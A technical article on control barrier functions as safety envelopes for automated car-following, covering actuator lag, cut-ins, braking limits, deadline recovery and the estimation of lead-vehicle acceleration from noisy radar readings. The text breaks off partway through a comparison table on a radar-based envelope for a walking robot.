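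### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that the car immediately accelerates exactly as commanded. Real cars have actuator lag. After the 2025 freeway test, Gunter and colleagues suspected that the car had braked less than the formula specified.

It also assumes exact measurements. With *T* = 2 s and *k* = 0.1, an error of 1 m in the gap shifts the limit by 0.05 m/s², while an error of 1 m/s in the relative speed shifts it by 0.5 m/s².

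The assumption of unlimited brakes is the most serious one, because it affects which states are actually safe. On the boundary, the car has to brake at (*v* − *vl*)/*T*. If its brakes can deliver at most *B*, it can stay in the set only while the closing speed is no more than *T·B*, which is 12 m/s for *T* = 2 s and *B* = 6 m/s². A car travelling at 30 m/s, 60 metres behind a stationary vehicle, has *h* = 0 and counts as safe. But the limit requires it to brake at 15 m/s², and at 6 m/s² it needs 75 metres to stop.

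A designer can fix this by requiring extra spare distance at high closing speeds. When the car brakes fully behind a vehicle at constant speed, *h* keeps falling until the closing speed drops to *T·B*, by which point *h* has fallen by (*v* − *vl* − *T·B*)²/(2*B*) metres. In the example, this is 18²/12 = 27 metres, so the car must start braking fully at a gap of 87 metres, not 60.

On a clear approach, the ordinary limit usually avoids the problem by starting to brake early. With *k* = 0.1, braking for a stationary vehicle would begin at 360 metres. If the RAV4's radar detected the vehicle at its full range of about 250 metres, the first command would be −5.5 m/s², and the braking would then ease. The situation is much more dangerous when a lead vehicle changes lanes and reveals a stopped car 70 metres ahead. The safety function is then +10 m, the limit is −14.5 m/s², and a car that brakes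 at 6 m/s² will hit the stopped car.

This example also violates the last assumption, that the lead vehicle stays the same. The proof relies on *h* changing smoothly, but the gap and the lead speed both jump when one vehicle replaces another.

Differences in braking ability between vehicles also matter. A truck that can brake at no more than 6 m/s² cannot stay on the boundary behind a car that stops from 30 m/s at 9 m/s², because the truck would have to follow a smoothed version of the car's deceleration, which peaks at 7.3 m/s².

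The general theory covers limited brakes in the sense that Ames and colleagues call a function a control barrier function only if every state has an available command that satisfies the rule. The time-gap function fails this test wherever the closing speed is too high for the spare distance. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) reports a simulation of a car with bounded braking force following a decelerating leader, using a distance-based barrier. Whether an allowable command existed depended heavily on the chosen rates, so the paper proposes adjusting them while driving. In the simulation, one rate began to rise as the command approached the braking limit. Adjusting the rates can keep the computation from failing, but it does not increase the available braking force.

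### Starting outside the safe set

After a cut-in, *h* may be negative, but the inequality from the proof still applies, so the violation shrinks at least as fast as e^(−kt). The car therefore returns towards the safe set without a separate recovery program.

In the 20-metre cut-in, the vehicle ahead holds a steady 25 m/s and the nominal controller keeps commanding 30 m/s, with *k* = 0.1. The gap narrows to 16.4 metres after 1.7 seconds, when the speeds are equal. The car slows to about 22.7 m/s in just under six seconds, then gradually speeds up while the gap continues to open. The violation falls from 40 metres to 15 metres after ten seconds and 2 metres after thirty, but in theory it never reaches zero.

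However, Gunter and Work (2022) prove in *Safe driving with control barrier functions in mixed autonomy traffic* that the time-gap barrier cannot guarantee collision avoidance after a cut-in. Braking raises *h* by reducing *v*, and *h* can keep rising even as the gap shrinks to zero.

A collision can happen even when the brakes are good enough to prevent it. With the Nashville values, suppose a vehicle at 20 m/s cuts in eight metres ahead of a car at 30 m/s. The first command is −7.6 m/s², which good tyres can deliver on a dry road. If the car held that rate, it would match the other vehicle's speed with 1.4 metres left. But the limit relaxes as the closing speed falls. After about 1.35 seconds, the car is braking at only 3.6 m/s² and hits the other vehicle at a relative speed of 2.7 m/s.

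*Graceful Vehicle Collision Avoidance using a Second-Order Nonlinear Barrier Constraint* (Moon, Orosz and Fathy, 2025) simulates a harsher case, in which a vehicle at 10 m/s appears 10 metres ahead of a car at 30 m/s. It uses *T* = 2 s, *s0* = 2 m and *k* = 0.5, and puts no limit on the brakes. By the formula, the gap reaches zero after about 0.8 seconds, by which time *h* has risen from −52 to −35 metres. In the same simulation, a car that began 30 metres behind the slower vehicle did not collide, although it too started far outside the safe set.

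Gunter and Work add a second barrier function that keeps the space gap above zero, with simple logic to switch between the two. They show that the pair can avoid collisions after cut-ins and gradually restores the time gap. The second function depends only on distance, so it has to be differentiated twice.

Moon and colleagues instead use a single function, the ratio of the actual gap to the required one. The ratio is 1 at the edge of the safe set and 0 at a collision, and the required rate of improvement grows without bound as the ratio approaches 0. Their simulated car avoided a collision from all three starting gaps of 10, 30 and 70 metres. But from 10 metres, the formula's first command is about −560 m/s², or 57 times the acceleration of gravity. A second version adds a braking limit and lets the program relax the safety constraint if the two conflict.

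No formula can prevent a collision for a real car in that 10-metre case, because shedding 20 m/s of closing speed in 10 metres takes a steady 20 m/s² of braking, and tyres deliver less than half of that. These remedies are useful in cases less severe than that but more severe than ordinary cut-ins, such as the eight-metre example, where the brakes are strong enough but the time-gap formula releases them too soon. A simple safeguard would be to compute the steady braking needed to match speeds within the remaining gap, (*v* − *vl*)²/(2*s*), and never brake less than that while the car is outside the safe set and closing.

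### Recovering by a deadline

Exponential recovery has no end point. Two methods from 2026 let the designer set one.

Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Constricting Tubes for Prescribed-Time Safe Control*, temporarily enlarge the safe set until it just contains the car, then shrink it back to the original by the deadline. The envelope only has to keep the car inside the shrinking set, so the usual proof still applies. In their example, a car travelling at 24 m/s is 30 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s. The required time gap is 1.8 seconds, so the car is 13.2 metres too close, and braking is limited to a quarter of gravity for comfort. At the start, braking at that limit raises *h* by only 0.70 metres per second, because most of its effect offsets the closing speed. If the set shrinks at a constant rate, the earliest feasible deadline is the 13.2-metre violation divided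 by this initial rate, which is 18.79 seconds before rounding the rate.

Gadginmath and colleagues call this the minimum recovery time, but it is a minimum only for that constant rate. As the car slows, the closing speed falls and *h* can rise much faster. By the same equations, full braking from the start would restore the time gap in about three seconds, but would slow the car to about 16 m/s. The calculation is still useful because an engineer can check whether the brakes can meet a deadline before anyone drives the car. It does not show that every later state will have a feasible command, a question they leave to future work.

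*Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking* (Chen, Cassandras and colleagues, 2026) makes *h* follow a chosen curve that reaches zero exactly at the deadline. In its simulation, a car at 20 m/s was 20 metres behind a vehicle at 15 m/s and had 15 seconds to recover. It recovered at 15 seconds, later than with two earlier methods. The new method's control effort, measured as the sum of squared accelerations, was about 25 percent lower than that of one earlier method and 65 percent lower than that of the other.

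Chen and colleagues designed the method for roundabouts, where exact timing makes sense because a car must restore its gap before it reaches the next merging point. A freeway cut-in has no such deadline, and a car that recovers early spends less time too close to the car ahead. Exact timing also conflicts with the idea of a filter, because the program must set the acceleration throughout the recovery and would overrule an untrusted controller that commanded harder braking. If the envelope imposes only an upper limit on acceleration, the car restores its gap by the deadline or earlier, which is all a freeway envelope needs.

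In their car-following examples, both methods prescribe a path for the time-gap function, not the gap itself. Neither alone would prevent the eight-metre collision, and a long deadline would make it worse because the car would brake less at first.

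## Finding which speeds and accelerations the envelope must know

The limit derived above depends on the gap, the car's own speed and the lead vehicle's speed. Gunter and colleagues included the lead vehicle's acceleration in their Nashville model because it changes the lead speed, but the limit does not depend on it. The safety function *h* = *s* − *T·v* − *s0* contains no lead speed, so its rate of change contains no lead acceleration. The limit is independent of lead acceleration only if the car accelerates exactly as commanded, without delay. If the model includes actuator lag, the limit also depends on the lead vehicle's acceleration, which a radar does not measure directly.

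### How far lag pushes the car out of the safe set

The usual model of actuator lag is

da/dt = (u − a)/τ

where *a* is the car's actual acceleration, *u* is the command and τ is the time constant. If τ is 0.5 seconds and the envelope commands braking at 3 m/s², the car brakes at 1.9 m/s² after half a second and 2.6 m/s² after one second. The examples below use this value. It lies within the range of lags simulated by Chen, Orosz and Molnar (2024), in *Safe and Stable Connected Cruise Control for Connected Automated Vehicles*, which runs up to one second.

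If the simple limit governs a car with lag, the equations combine to

dh/dt + k·h = T·τ·da/dt

Without lag, the right side would be zero and *h* could not become negative. Lag makes the right side negative while the car's braking is increasing. In a single braking event that starts on the boundary, the violation can reach at most *T·τ* times the car's maximum deceleration. For *T* = 2 s and τ = 0.5 s, that is one metre for every m/s² of deceleration.

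Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 30 m/s with 60 metres between them, and *k* = 0.1 per second. If the lead vehicle brakes at 3 m/s² for four seconds, the following car ends up 2.2 metres inside its minimum gap. If the lead vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² until it stops, the violation reaches 4.4 metres. A lag of this size could produce violations like those on the freeway in 2025, which reached 3.4 metres, but so could other errors.

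Lag also makes it harder to do without an envelope. Chen and colleagues studied an ordinary car-following controller that had to keep a time gap of 1.67 seconds plus one metre behind a vehicle braking at up to 7 m/s². The range of settings they could prove safe shrank as the lag grew, and no setting met their conditions once the lag exceeded 0.3 seconds.

### Deriving a limit that accounts for lag

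With lag, the command changes the acceleration only gradually, so it no longer appears in the first derivative of *h*:

dh/dt = (vl − v) − T·a

Differentiating again brings in the command, together with the lead vehicle's acceleration *al*:

d²h/dt² = (al − a) − (T/τ)·(u − a)

The envelope now applies the barrier rule twice. It defines *m* = dh/dt + *k2·h* and requires *m* to fall no faster than *k1* times its current value. If *m* starts at zero or above, the earlier proof keeps it there. But *m* ≥ 0 means that *h* falls no faster than *k2·h*, so the same proof keeps *h* at zero or above as well. Written out, the requirement is

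d²h/dt² + (k1 + k2)·dh/dt + k1·k2·h ≥ 0

and solving for the command gives

u ≤ a + (τ/T)·[(al − a) + (k1 + k2)·(vl − v − T·a) + k1·k2·h]

Chen and colleagues derive the same limit in slightly different notation.

In the earlier case, a car at 30 m/s was 70 metres behind a vehicle at 25 m/s, and the simple limit was −2.0 m/s². With *k1* = 0.1 and *k2* = 2, and neither vehicle accelerating, the new limit is −2.1 m/s². If the lead vehicle is braking at 4 m/s², the limit drops to −3.1 m/s², because the closing speed is about to grow. If the lead vehicle holds its speed and the car is already braking at 2 m/s², the limit rises to −1.5 m/s².

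Choosing *k2* = 1/τ = 2 makes the formula equal to the simple limit computed for the gap and speeds that the two vehicles would have τ seconds from now if these kept changing at their current rates. Chen, Molnar and Orosz (2026) develop this idea for a wider class of systems in *Lag-Compensating Control Barrier Functions for Feasible Safety-critical Control*. They prove that if the original commands stayed within the actuator's limits, the lag-compensated ones do too, provided the system starts in the new, usually smaller safe set.

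This assurance does not extend to other gains. In the same 70-metre example, with neither vehicle accelerating, raising *k2* from 2 to 6 changes the limit from −2.1 to −6.1 m/s². In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, an ordinary twice-applied rule required braking harder than the vehicle's limit of 8 m/s². They also warn that such a rule can be invalid because the command may not affect the condition in some states. This cannot happen with the time-gap function, because the command's coefficient is always −*T*/τ.

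The new guarantee also has a stricter starting condition. When acceleration was assumed to be instant, a car exactly on the boundary was safe at any closing speed its brakes could handle. Now *m* must also be at least zero, so a car on the boundary that is closing at 5 m/s must already be braking at 2.5 m/s². If it only commanded that braking on reaching the boundary, it would leave the safe set while its brakes responded.

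### What a second lag adds

A real braking system may respond in stages. For instance, the brake pressure approaches its target with one time constant, and the car's deceleration follows the pressure with a second, σ. The command then first appears in the third derivative of *h*. Differentiating *al* − *a* once more produces the lead vehicle's jerk, the rate at which its acceleration changes.

The envelope then needs a third gain, τσ/*T*, which multiplies the lead vehicle's jerk in the limit. With τ = 0.5 s, σ = 0.2 s and *T* = 2 s, this gain is 0.05 s. If the driver ahead goes from no braking to braking at 6 m/s² in 0.3 s, the jerk is −20 m/s³, which lowers the limit by 1 m/s² for those 0.3 s. Each further lag would add the next higher derivative of the lead vehicle's motion, which is harder to obtain from radar.

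### The signals and where they come from

The table lists what a car-following envelope needs under each model. The limit uses only the difference between the two speeds, so the lead vehicle's speed does not need a separate row.

| Signal | Source | Measured or inferred | First needed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space gap | Radar range, from the travel time of the echo | Measured | Instant acceleration |
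| Own speed | Wheel-speed sensors | Measured | Instant acceleration |
| Relative speed | Radar Doppler shift, the change in the echo's frequency | Measured | Instant acceleration |
| Own acceleration | Inertial sensor, or the rate of change of wheel speed | Measured by the inertial sensor, inferred from the wheels | One lag |
| Lead acceleration | Rate of change of relative speed plus own acceleration | Inferred | One lag |
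| Lead acceleration | Radio message from the lead vehicle | Measured by the lead vehicle, then received | One lag |
| Own jerk | Rate of change of own acceleration | Inferred | Two lags |
| Lead jerk | Rate of change of the lead acceleration estimate | Inferred | Two lags |

Even the measured signals can contain errors. A forward-facing inertial sensor also picks up part of gravity on a slope, so a 3 percent gradient shifts its reading by about 0.3 m/s². In the example limit above, the own-acceleration term has a coefficient of −0.3, so this error moves the limit by only 0.09 m/s². An error of 1 m/s² in the lead acceleration moves the limit by τ/*T*, or 0.25 m/s².

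### Trading model error for estimation error

George Gunter, the lead author of both freeway tests, encountered this problem with road data. According to a summary of his work from the Link Lab at the University of Virginia, he used system identification to fit a model's parameters to the commands and responses recorded in a road test of the instant-acceleration limit. A model with lag described the car more accurately, but the barrier function built on it required estimates of other vehicles' accelerations, which introduced a new error. Gunter and his colleagues had already warned in their Nashville study that these accelerations might be difficult to estimate from radar.

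The example with a lead vehicle braking at 3 m/s² for four seconds shows how large this new error can be. If the lag-aware limit uses the exact lead acceleration, the car stays on the boundary and the violation is zero. If the lead acceleration is set to zero, the formula accounts for the car's own braking, which reduces the closing speed, but not for the lead vehicle's braking, which increases it. The envelope therefore brakes too gently, and the violation reaches 4.7 metres, more than twice the 2.2 metres under the simple limit that ignores lag.

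The violation is proportional to the error in the lead acceleration. An estimate that captured only half of the braking would leave the car 2.3 metres inside its gap, about the same violation as with the simple limit. In this case, the better model is worth using only if the estimate captures more than about half of the lead vehicle's braking. The break-even point depends on the gains and on the type of error, since an estimate can be accurate but late.

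Simulations can hide this difficulty. Chen and colleagues tested their lag-aware limit with speeds recorded from human drivers and a lag of 0.6 seconds. The controller left the safe set without the envelope but stayed inside with it. In these runs, the car received radio messages from a vehicle two or six places ahead, but the vehicle directly ahead had no radio. The sensors in their model measure that vehicle's distance and speed, but the limit also uses its acceleration, which a real car would have had to estimate.

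*Adaptive Estimation-Based Safety-Critical Cruise Control of Vehicular Platoons* (Bohara and Farzan, 2023) addresses this problem with a controller that estimates the preceding vehicle's state without radio and a barrier function that allows for errors in the estimate. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* instead keeps the simple model for a truck and treats the mismatch between commanded and actual braking as a disturbance. This avoids the extra signals, but the truck needs a margin large enough for the disturbance.

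### Assuming the worst

An envelope does not need the lead vehicle's acceleration if it assumes that vehicle is always braking as hard as it can. Setting *al* to −8 m/s² lowers the example limit by a constant 2 m/s² compared with a lead vehicle that holds its speed. A car behind a steadily moving vehicle then drops back until the spare distance makes up for the lower limit. This happens when *k1·k2·h* equals 8, which is 8/(0.1 × 2) = 40 metres beyond the car's minimum gap. At 30 m/s, it follows at 100 metres instead of 60, a time gap of 3.3 seconds.

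A larger *k1* reduces the extra distance. With *k1* = 0.5, it is only 8 metres, but the envelope reacts much more sharply to cut-ins, as the simple limit did with a larger *k*.

A different safety function can remove the lead acceleration entirely. Chen, Molnar and Orosz (2025), in *Feasible Safe Connected Cruise Control with Backstepping Control Barrier Functions*, build theirs around the car's stopping distance:

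h = s − s0 − v²/(2·μ1) − (a + μ1)²/(2·μ2)

Here μ1 is a chosen braking rate, and μ2 determines how much extra distance the car keeps when it is not yet braking at that rate. The only lead-vehicle quantity in *h* is the gap, so the only one in its first derivative is the lead speed. That derivative already includes the command, because *h* includes the car's own acceleration. The limit therefore needs the gap, both speeds and the car's own acceleration, one signal fewer than the time-gap limit with lag.

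Chen and colleagues assume brakes that can deliver 8 m/s². Without lag, their settings (μ1 = 8 and no μ2 term) require a gap of 40 metres at a steady 25 m/s. With a lag of 0.6 seconds, they reduce μ1 to 6 and set μ2 to 0.8, so that the command never exceeds what the brakes can do. The required gap is then 1 + 52 + 22.5, or about 76 metres, compared with 50 metres under the two-second rule. This longer gap comes with a much stronger guarantee. The proof assumes only that the lead vehicle does not reverse, so it holds even if that vehicle stops dead, and it accounts for the braking limit, which the time-gap function does not. In simulation, the car stopped safely behind a vehicle braking at 10 m/s², harder than its own brakes allowed.

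A three-second gap is long for a busy freeway, so a stopping-distance envelope makes more sense on a closed site or as a reserve limit for emergencies.

### Receiving the acceleration by radio

If the lead vehicle broadcasts its acceleration, the envelope does not have to assume a value for it. *Decentralized Merging Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Deshpande and Jankovic, 2025) relies on the standard Basic Safety Message, which an equipped vehicle sends ten times a second. The message includes the vehicle's position, speed, acceleration, heading and size. It arrives even when another vehicle blocks the line of sight, and the paper's merging controller needs a range of only 75 to 100 metres.

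At ten messages a second, a reading can become a tenth of a second old before the next one arrives, even without transmission delay. If the lead vehicle's braking builds up at 10 m/s³, the received acceleration is then wrong by up to 1 m/s². This changes the example limit by up to 0.25 m/s², which is small compared with the effect of having no information. Molnar, Alan and colleagues (2022) also use a connected lead vehicle. Their design for an automated truck combines a barrier function with a prediction of the truck's state.

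The main problem is that the lead vehicle has to be equipped to send messages. After a cut-in, the car may be following one that isn't, and the envelope then has to use an estimate or a bound. The envelope also has to match each message to the correct vehicle on the radar, since a message could come from a vehicle in the next lane that is speeding up while the one ahead is braking.

Deshpande and Jankovic wanted their controller to work with on-board sensors as a backup, but note that acceleration measurements tend to be noisy. They therefore model each vehicle as following a speed command through a smoothing filter. If the controller smooths its prediction of another vehicle's command with the same time constant, it can compare the result with that vehicle's measured speed without needing its acceleration. This worked for merging vehicles in their simulations. However, the smoothing is part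 of the controller's model, not the brakes, so it does not by itself compensate for actuator lag.

### Bounding the acceleration statistically

The lead vehicle rarely brakes at 8 m/s², so a bound based on recorded driving could be much less restrictive. Lee, Han and Chung (2026) propose such a method in *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*. They sort a sample of lead accelerations and choose a braking rate that only a small fraction exceed. Conformal prediction then gives a guarantee for future accelerations without assuming the shape of their distribution, but it requires the sample and the future values to be independent draws from the same distribution.

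Lee and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials of ten seconds each. The bound averaged 2.10 m/s² instead of the worst case of 8 m/s², which raised the acceleration limit by 5.90 m/s² on average. The car met the safety criterion in 99.97 percent of trials, compared with the 85 percent the method guaranteed. Without the finite-sample correction, the car met it in only 52 percent.

The criterion is weaker than that figure might suggest, because a drive with many brief violations could pass. The simulation advanced in steps of 0.01 seconds, and the guarantee covered ten steps, or a tenth of a second. A trial passed if the car, starting from a safe state, stayed safe for the next tenth of a second in at least 80 percent of cases.

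The gain of 5.90 m/s² also depends on their safety function. Because this function contains the lead speed, the lead acceleration enters the limit directly, even without lag, with a coefficient of 1 instead of τ/*T*. The parameters also let the car use up almost its entire safety margin in one step. With these settings, a car under the worst-case bound would settle only three centimetres further back than one under the statistical bound. The choice of bound would matter far more in the lag-aware time-gap envelope, where lowering it from 8 to 2.10 m/s² would cut the extra following distance from 40 metres to 10.5.

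Real driving does not fit the independence assumption. The simulation drew a new random acceleration for the lead vehicle every hundredth of a second, so hard braking in one step was usually gone in the next. Over a ten-second trial, the vehicle's speed typically changed by only about 0.2 m/s. A driver who brakes at 3 m/s² for two seconds slows by 6 m/s and exceeds the bound in 200 consecutive steps. Under the simulated distribution, the chance of 200 such draws in a row is about one in 10⁴²⁵.

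An ordinary braking event can also exceed a limit that the trials never reached. The car in the trials started 20 metres behind the lead vehicle, with both at 20 m/s, and could brake at no more than 0.3 *g*, or 2.9 m/s². If the lead vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² for three seconds and then holds its speed, the car hits it even if it brakes fully from the first instant. A worst-case bound could not prevent this collision either, but with independent draws, a simulation has practically no chance of revealing the problem.

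Calibrating the bound on real freeway data would make the distribution more realistic without making successive values independent. Suppose the lead vehicle exceeds the bound 2.2 percent of the time, roughly the rate the method allows per step. That is 79 seconds per hour, which could be 26 braking events of about three seconds each. During such an event, the chance that the next reading exceeds the bound is close to 100 percent. The sample would also contain less information than its size suggests, since 10,000 consecutive readings at this sampling rate cover only 100 seconds of driving and might include no hard braking at all. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover dependence over time or a change in the distribution, and suggest conformal methods designed for such data.

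A bound that fails for several seconds at a time can still be useful. In the lag-aware time-gap envelope, a car that has settled 10.5 metres beyond its minimum gap can use this spare distance when the lead vehicle brakes. If the lead vehicle brakes from 30 m/s to a stop at 6 m/s², its braking exceeds the bound for five seconds, but the car ends up only 0.7 metres inside its minimum gap. With these gains, the loss of spare distance depends mainly on the total speed the lead vehicle loses during the event, and much less on its braking in any one step. It would therefore make more sense to calibrate the bound on the speed lost in complete braking events. Events recorded behind different vehicles on different days would also be much closer to independent.

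## Estimating speeds and accelerations from noisy sensors

Without a radio message or an assumed bound, an envelope that accounts for actuator lag has to estimate the lead vehicle's acceleration from successive speed readings. Each reading contains a small random error, and computing a rate of change from the readings makes the error much larger. Using more readings reduces the error but delays the estimate.

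### How differentiation amplifies noise

The simplest way to estimate acceleration is to subtract the previous speed reading from the current one and divide by the time between them. Suppose the readings arrive 20 times a second, with independent random errors of 0.1 m/s (one standard deviation). The difference between two readings then has an error of √2 × 0.1 = 0.14 m/s. Dividing by 0.05 seconds gives an acceleration error of 2.8 m/s², about as much as firm braking. Sampling faster makes the estimate worse, because the true change in speed between readings gets smaller while the error in the difference stays the same.

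*What is a Relevant Signal-to-Noise Ratio for Numerical Differentiation?* (Verma, Almuhaihi and Bernstein, 2025) derives general formulas for the error in numerical derivatives. If σ is the error of one reading and Δt is the time between readings, the error is √2·σ/Δt after one differentiation and √6·σ/Δt² after two. Estimating acceleration from distance readings alone takes two differentiations. With a range error of 0.1 metres at 20 readings a second, the acceleration error is 98 m/s², ten times the acceleration of gravity.

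They also show that the usual signal-to-noise ratio is a poor guide to the error in the derivative. In one of their examples, raising the noise frequency hardly changes the ratio, but the error in the derivative grows in proportion to the frequency. An engineer therefore can't tell how accurate an acceleration estimate will be from the size of a radar's speed error alone. A constant error of 0.5 m/s, for example, wouldn't affect the estimate, because it cancels when one speed reading is subtracted from another.

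Bhadani, Bunting and colleagues describe this problem in *Real-Time Distance Estimation and Filtering of Vehicle Headways*, using the car that calmed traffic waves on the track in Tucson. Its laser rangefinder measured distance 75 times a second but did not measure speed. With the car parked about 18 metres from a stationary target, the distance readings scattered by only 1.4 centimetres. The formula predicts a speed error of 1.5 m/s from this scatter, and the team measured 1.7 m/s.

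### What averaging costs

A better estimate fits a straight line through the last *N* speed readings and takes its slope as the acceleration. The error of the slope is

σ·√12 / (Δt·√(N·(N² − 1)))

and the delay is

(N − 1)·Δt / 2

The delay arises because the slope describes the middle of the window, which is already in the past. For the same readings as before, the formulas give:

| Readings in the line | Error in acceleration | Delay |
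|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.83 m/s² | 0.03 s |
| 5 | 0.63 m/s² | 0.10 s |
| 10 | 0.22 m/s² | 0.23 s |
| 20 | 0.08 m/s² | 0.48 s |

Doubling the window roughly doubles the delay and cuts the error by a factor of about 2.8. This tradeoff is worthwhile at first, since going from two readings to five removes more than three quarters of the error and adds less than a tenth of a second of delay. Going from ten readings to twenty removes only another 0.14 m/s² and adds a quarter of a second.

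How much noise and delay the envelope can tolerate depends on how it uses the estimate. The lag-aware limit in the earlier examples moves by a quarter of any error in the lead vehicle's acceleration. The five-reading line therefore makes the limit fluctuate by about 0.16 m/s², which the car's own lag will partly smooth. The twenty-reading line makes the fluctuation negligible, but its estimate is half a second late. This delay alone would put the car about 0.6 metres inside its minimum gap in the earlier example, where the lead vehicle brakes at 3 m/s² for four seconds. A late estimate of the full braking is still much better than none, since the simple limit, which ignores lag, left the car 2.2 metres inside the gap.

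Bhadani and colleagues averaged 20 successive differences between distance readings, which cut the speed error from 1.7 to about 0.06 m/s for a delay of 0.133 seconds. The intermediate readings cancel in such an average, so the result depends only on the oldest and newest distances. Fitting a line to the same readings would give about half the error at the same delay. A camera at the centre of the circular track recorded at only 30 frames a second, so the same 20-sample average would have delayed its speed estimates by 0.333 seconds. The team concluded that the car could not have closed its gap in time using the camera.

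No program can avoid this trade-off entirely. Seeber and Haimovich (2021), in *Optimal Robust Exact Differentiation via Linear Adaptive Techniques*, prove that a differentiator without access to future readings cannot guarantee an error below 2·√(E·L), where *E* is the largest possible error in a reading and *L* is the largest possible second derivative of the signal. When the signal is the lead vehicle's speed, *L* is its largest possible jerk. If *E* is 0.1 m/s and *L* is 10 m/s³, the best possible guarantee is an acceleration error of at most 2 m/s².

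The proof uses a case in which the radar reports a constant speed. The true speed may have been 0.1 m/s above the reading when the driver started to brake, and may now be 0.1 m/s below it. With a jerk of 10 m/s³, losing that 0.2 m/s takes 0.2 seconds, by which time the vehicle is braking at 2 m/s². With the errors reversed, the vehicle could instead be speeding up at 2 m/s². Both cases produce identical readings, so any estimate of the acceleration is wrong by at least 2 m/s² in one of them.

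Independent random errors rarely combine in the worst way, so the five-reading line is usually much more accurate than this bound. Errors that drift slowly, for example because the radar echo moves across the back of a truck, come closer to the worst case. *Differentiator for Noisy Sampled Signals with Best Worst-Case Accuracy* (2021) shows that the best guaranteed accuracy is reached after a fixed number of readings, and that including older ones does not improve it.

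### Three common estimators when the lead vehicle brakes

A low-pass filter keeps a running estimate and moves it a fixed fraction of the way towards each new value. If the fraction is one tenth, the new estimate is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the latest difference between speed readings. The filter relies only on the true acceleration changing slowly and the noise changing fast, with no model of how vehicles move, so it smooths out part of any sudden braking along with the noise.

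In each cycle, a Kalman filter uses a model of the motion to predict the next reading from its current estimate. It then compares the prediction with the reading and corrects the estimate by a fraction of the difference. The fraction depends on two numbers that the designer supplies, one for the sensor's noise and one for how far the motion may depart from the model. If the designer expects a noisy sensor and motion close to the model, the corrections are small.

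The constant-velocity version estimates the gap and the relative speed, and assumes that the speed changes only by small random amounts. When the lead vehicle brakes hard, the predicted gaps are too long, and the filter needs several readings to correct them. During braking, the speed estimate lags the true value by the braking rate times the filtering delay. At 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.3 seconds, the estimate is 1.8 m/s too high, and the simple limit then permits 0.9 m/s² too much acceleration. If its only input is a measured speed, this filter reduces to a low-pass filter. It doesn't estimate acceleration, so a program that needs acceleration must differentiate the speed estimate.

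The constant-acceleration version also estimates acceleration, which it assumes changes only by small random amounts. It follows steady braking without a lasting error in speed. The assumption fails when braking starts or ends, so for a moment after the driver ahead releases the brake pedal, the filter's estimate still shows braking.

The table compares the methods for a lead vehicle that suddenly brakes at 6 m/s². Each method receives speed readings 20 times a second with an error of 0.1 m/s. The last three are set to have the same delay of 0.48 seconds for slow changes. The last four columns give the estimated braking in m/s² at different times after braking starts, leaving out noise.

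| Estimator | Error in acceleration | 0.1 s | 0.25 s | 0.5 s | 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line through 5 readings | 0.63 m/s² | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Line through 20 readings | 0.08 m/s² | 0.2 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| Low-pass filter | 0.21 m/s² | 1.1 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| Constant-acceleration Kalman filter | 0.06 m/s² | 0.3 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 5.7 |

The low-pass filter reacts soonest of the three slower methods because it gives the newest difference the most weight, but its estimate is noisier and older differences keep affecting it for a long time. The Kalman filter has the least noise, but after a quarter of a second its estimate shows only a fifth of the braking.

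A Kalman filter is optimal only for the motion its designer assumed. The setting in the table is best if the lead vehicle's acceleration changes by about 0.04 m/s² between readings, which describes calm driving. Sudden braking at 6 m/s² is 150 times that. Tuning the filter for larger changes lets through more noise during the many hours without hard braking. Tuning for the lowest average error therefore tends to give the wrong filter for a safety envelope, which must work during rare events such as hard braking.

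Verma, Sanjeevini and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Time Numerical Differentiation of Sampled Data Using Adaptive Input and State Estimation*, describe a Kalman filter that adjusts both noise settings while it runs, by comparing the actual size of its prediction errors with their expected size. In a simulation of a van sliding into the path of an oncoming one, the filter was more accurate than versions with fixed settings once it had settled. But the speed estimate took about 200 readings to settle, which would be ten seconds at 20 readings a second. A filter that has to restart with each new lead vehicle would therefore be least accurate just after a cut-in.

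### Why smoothed logs look better than live data

Much of the data that engineers use to study these systems has been smoothed in ways that a moving car could not manage. After the Nashville drives, Gunter and colleagues resampled the recorded signals at ten readings a second with a spline, a smooth curve fitted through the data. A spline normally uses readings from before and after each moment. The Savitzky–Golay filter, a common smoothing tool, also does this by fitting a polynomial to a window centred on that moment.

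A centred window adds no delay when it is applied to a recorded log. The slope of a line fitted through 21 speed readings gives the acceleration at the eleventh, and the analyst assigns it to that time. The car's computer can calculate the same slope, but only half a second after the eleventh reading, once the last ten have arrived. Verma, Sanjeevini and colleagues use the term "delay floor" for the error that remains even with perfect derivatives, which comes entirely from using a past value as if it were current.

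An engineer who replays a log through an envelope using the smoothed accelerations is therefore giving it data from half a second ahead, which it would not have on the road. The replay has to use the raw readings in their original order, with the filter that will run on the road. Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, set the same requirement for roadside sensors that feed live controllers, and add that the safety margin should reflect delays in perception, communication and computing.

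### Measuring the rate of change directly

A radar can get the relative speed from a single measurement, using the Doppler shift of the echo, so the program has to differentiate only once instead of twice to estimate the lead vehicle's acceleration. With the sensor errors used earlier, this reduces the error in the acceleration estimate from 98 to 2.8 m/s² before any averaging.

Mootz, Mojtahedi and Akhavian (2026), in *Radar-Native Control Barrier Functions*, tested how much measuring speed directly helps a safety envelope. The envelope limited the forward speed of a Unitree Go1, a four-legged walking robot, to keep it at least half a metre from any object. The safety function was the distance to the object minus half a metre, so it changed at the same rate as the distance, and the radar measured that rate directly.

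In simulation, objects approached the robot at 0.2 to 1.4 m/s from distances of 0.6 to 2 metres. The team ran 560 encounters and excluded 52 in which even an immediate retreat at the robot's top backward speed of 0.3 m/s would have failed. In the other 508, they varied only the source of the rate of change, keeping the robot, radar noise and safety margin the same. They also compared the sources on the real robot in 23 approaches by a person or a second robot.

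| Source of the rate of change | Simulated encounters closer than half a metre, of 508 | Median delay behind Doppler on the robot | Time spent retreating with nothing approaching |
|---|---|---|---|
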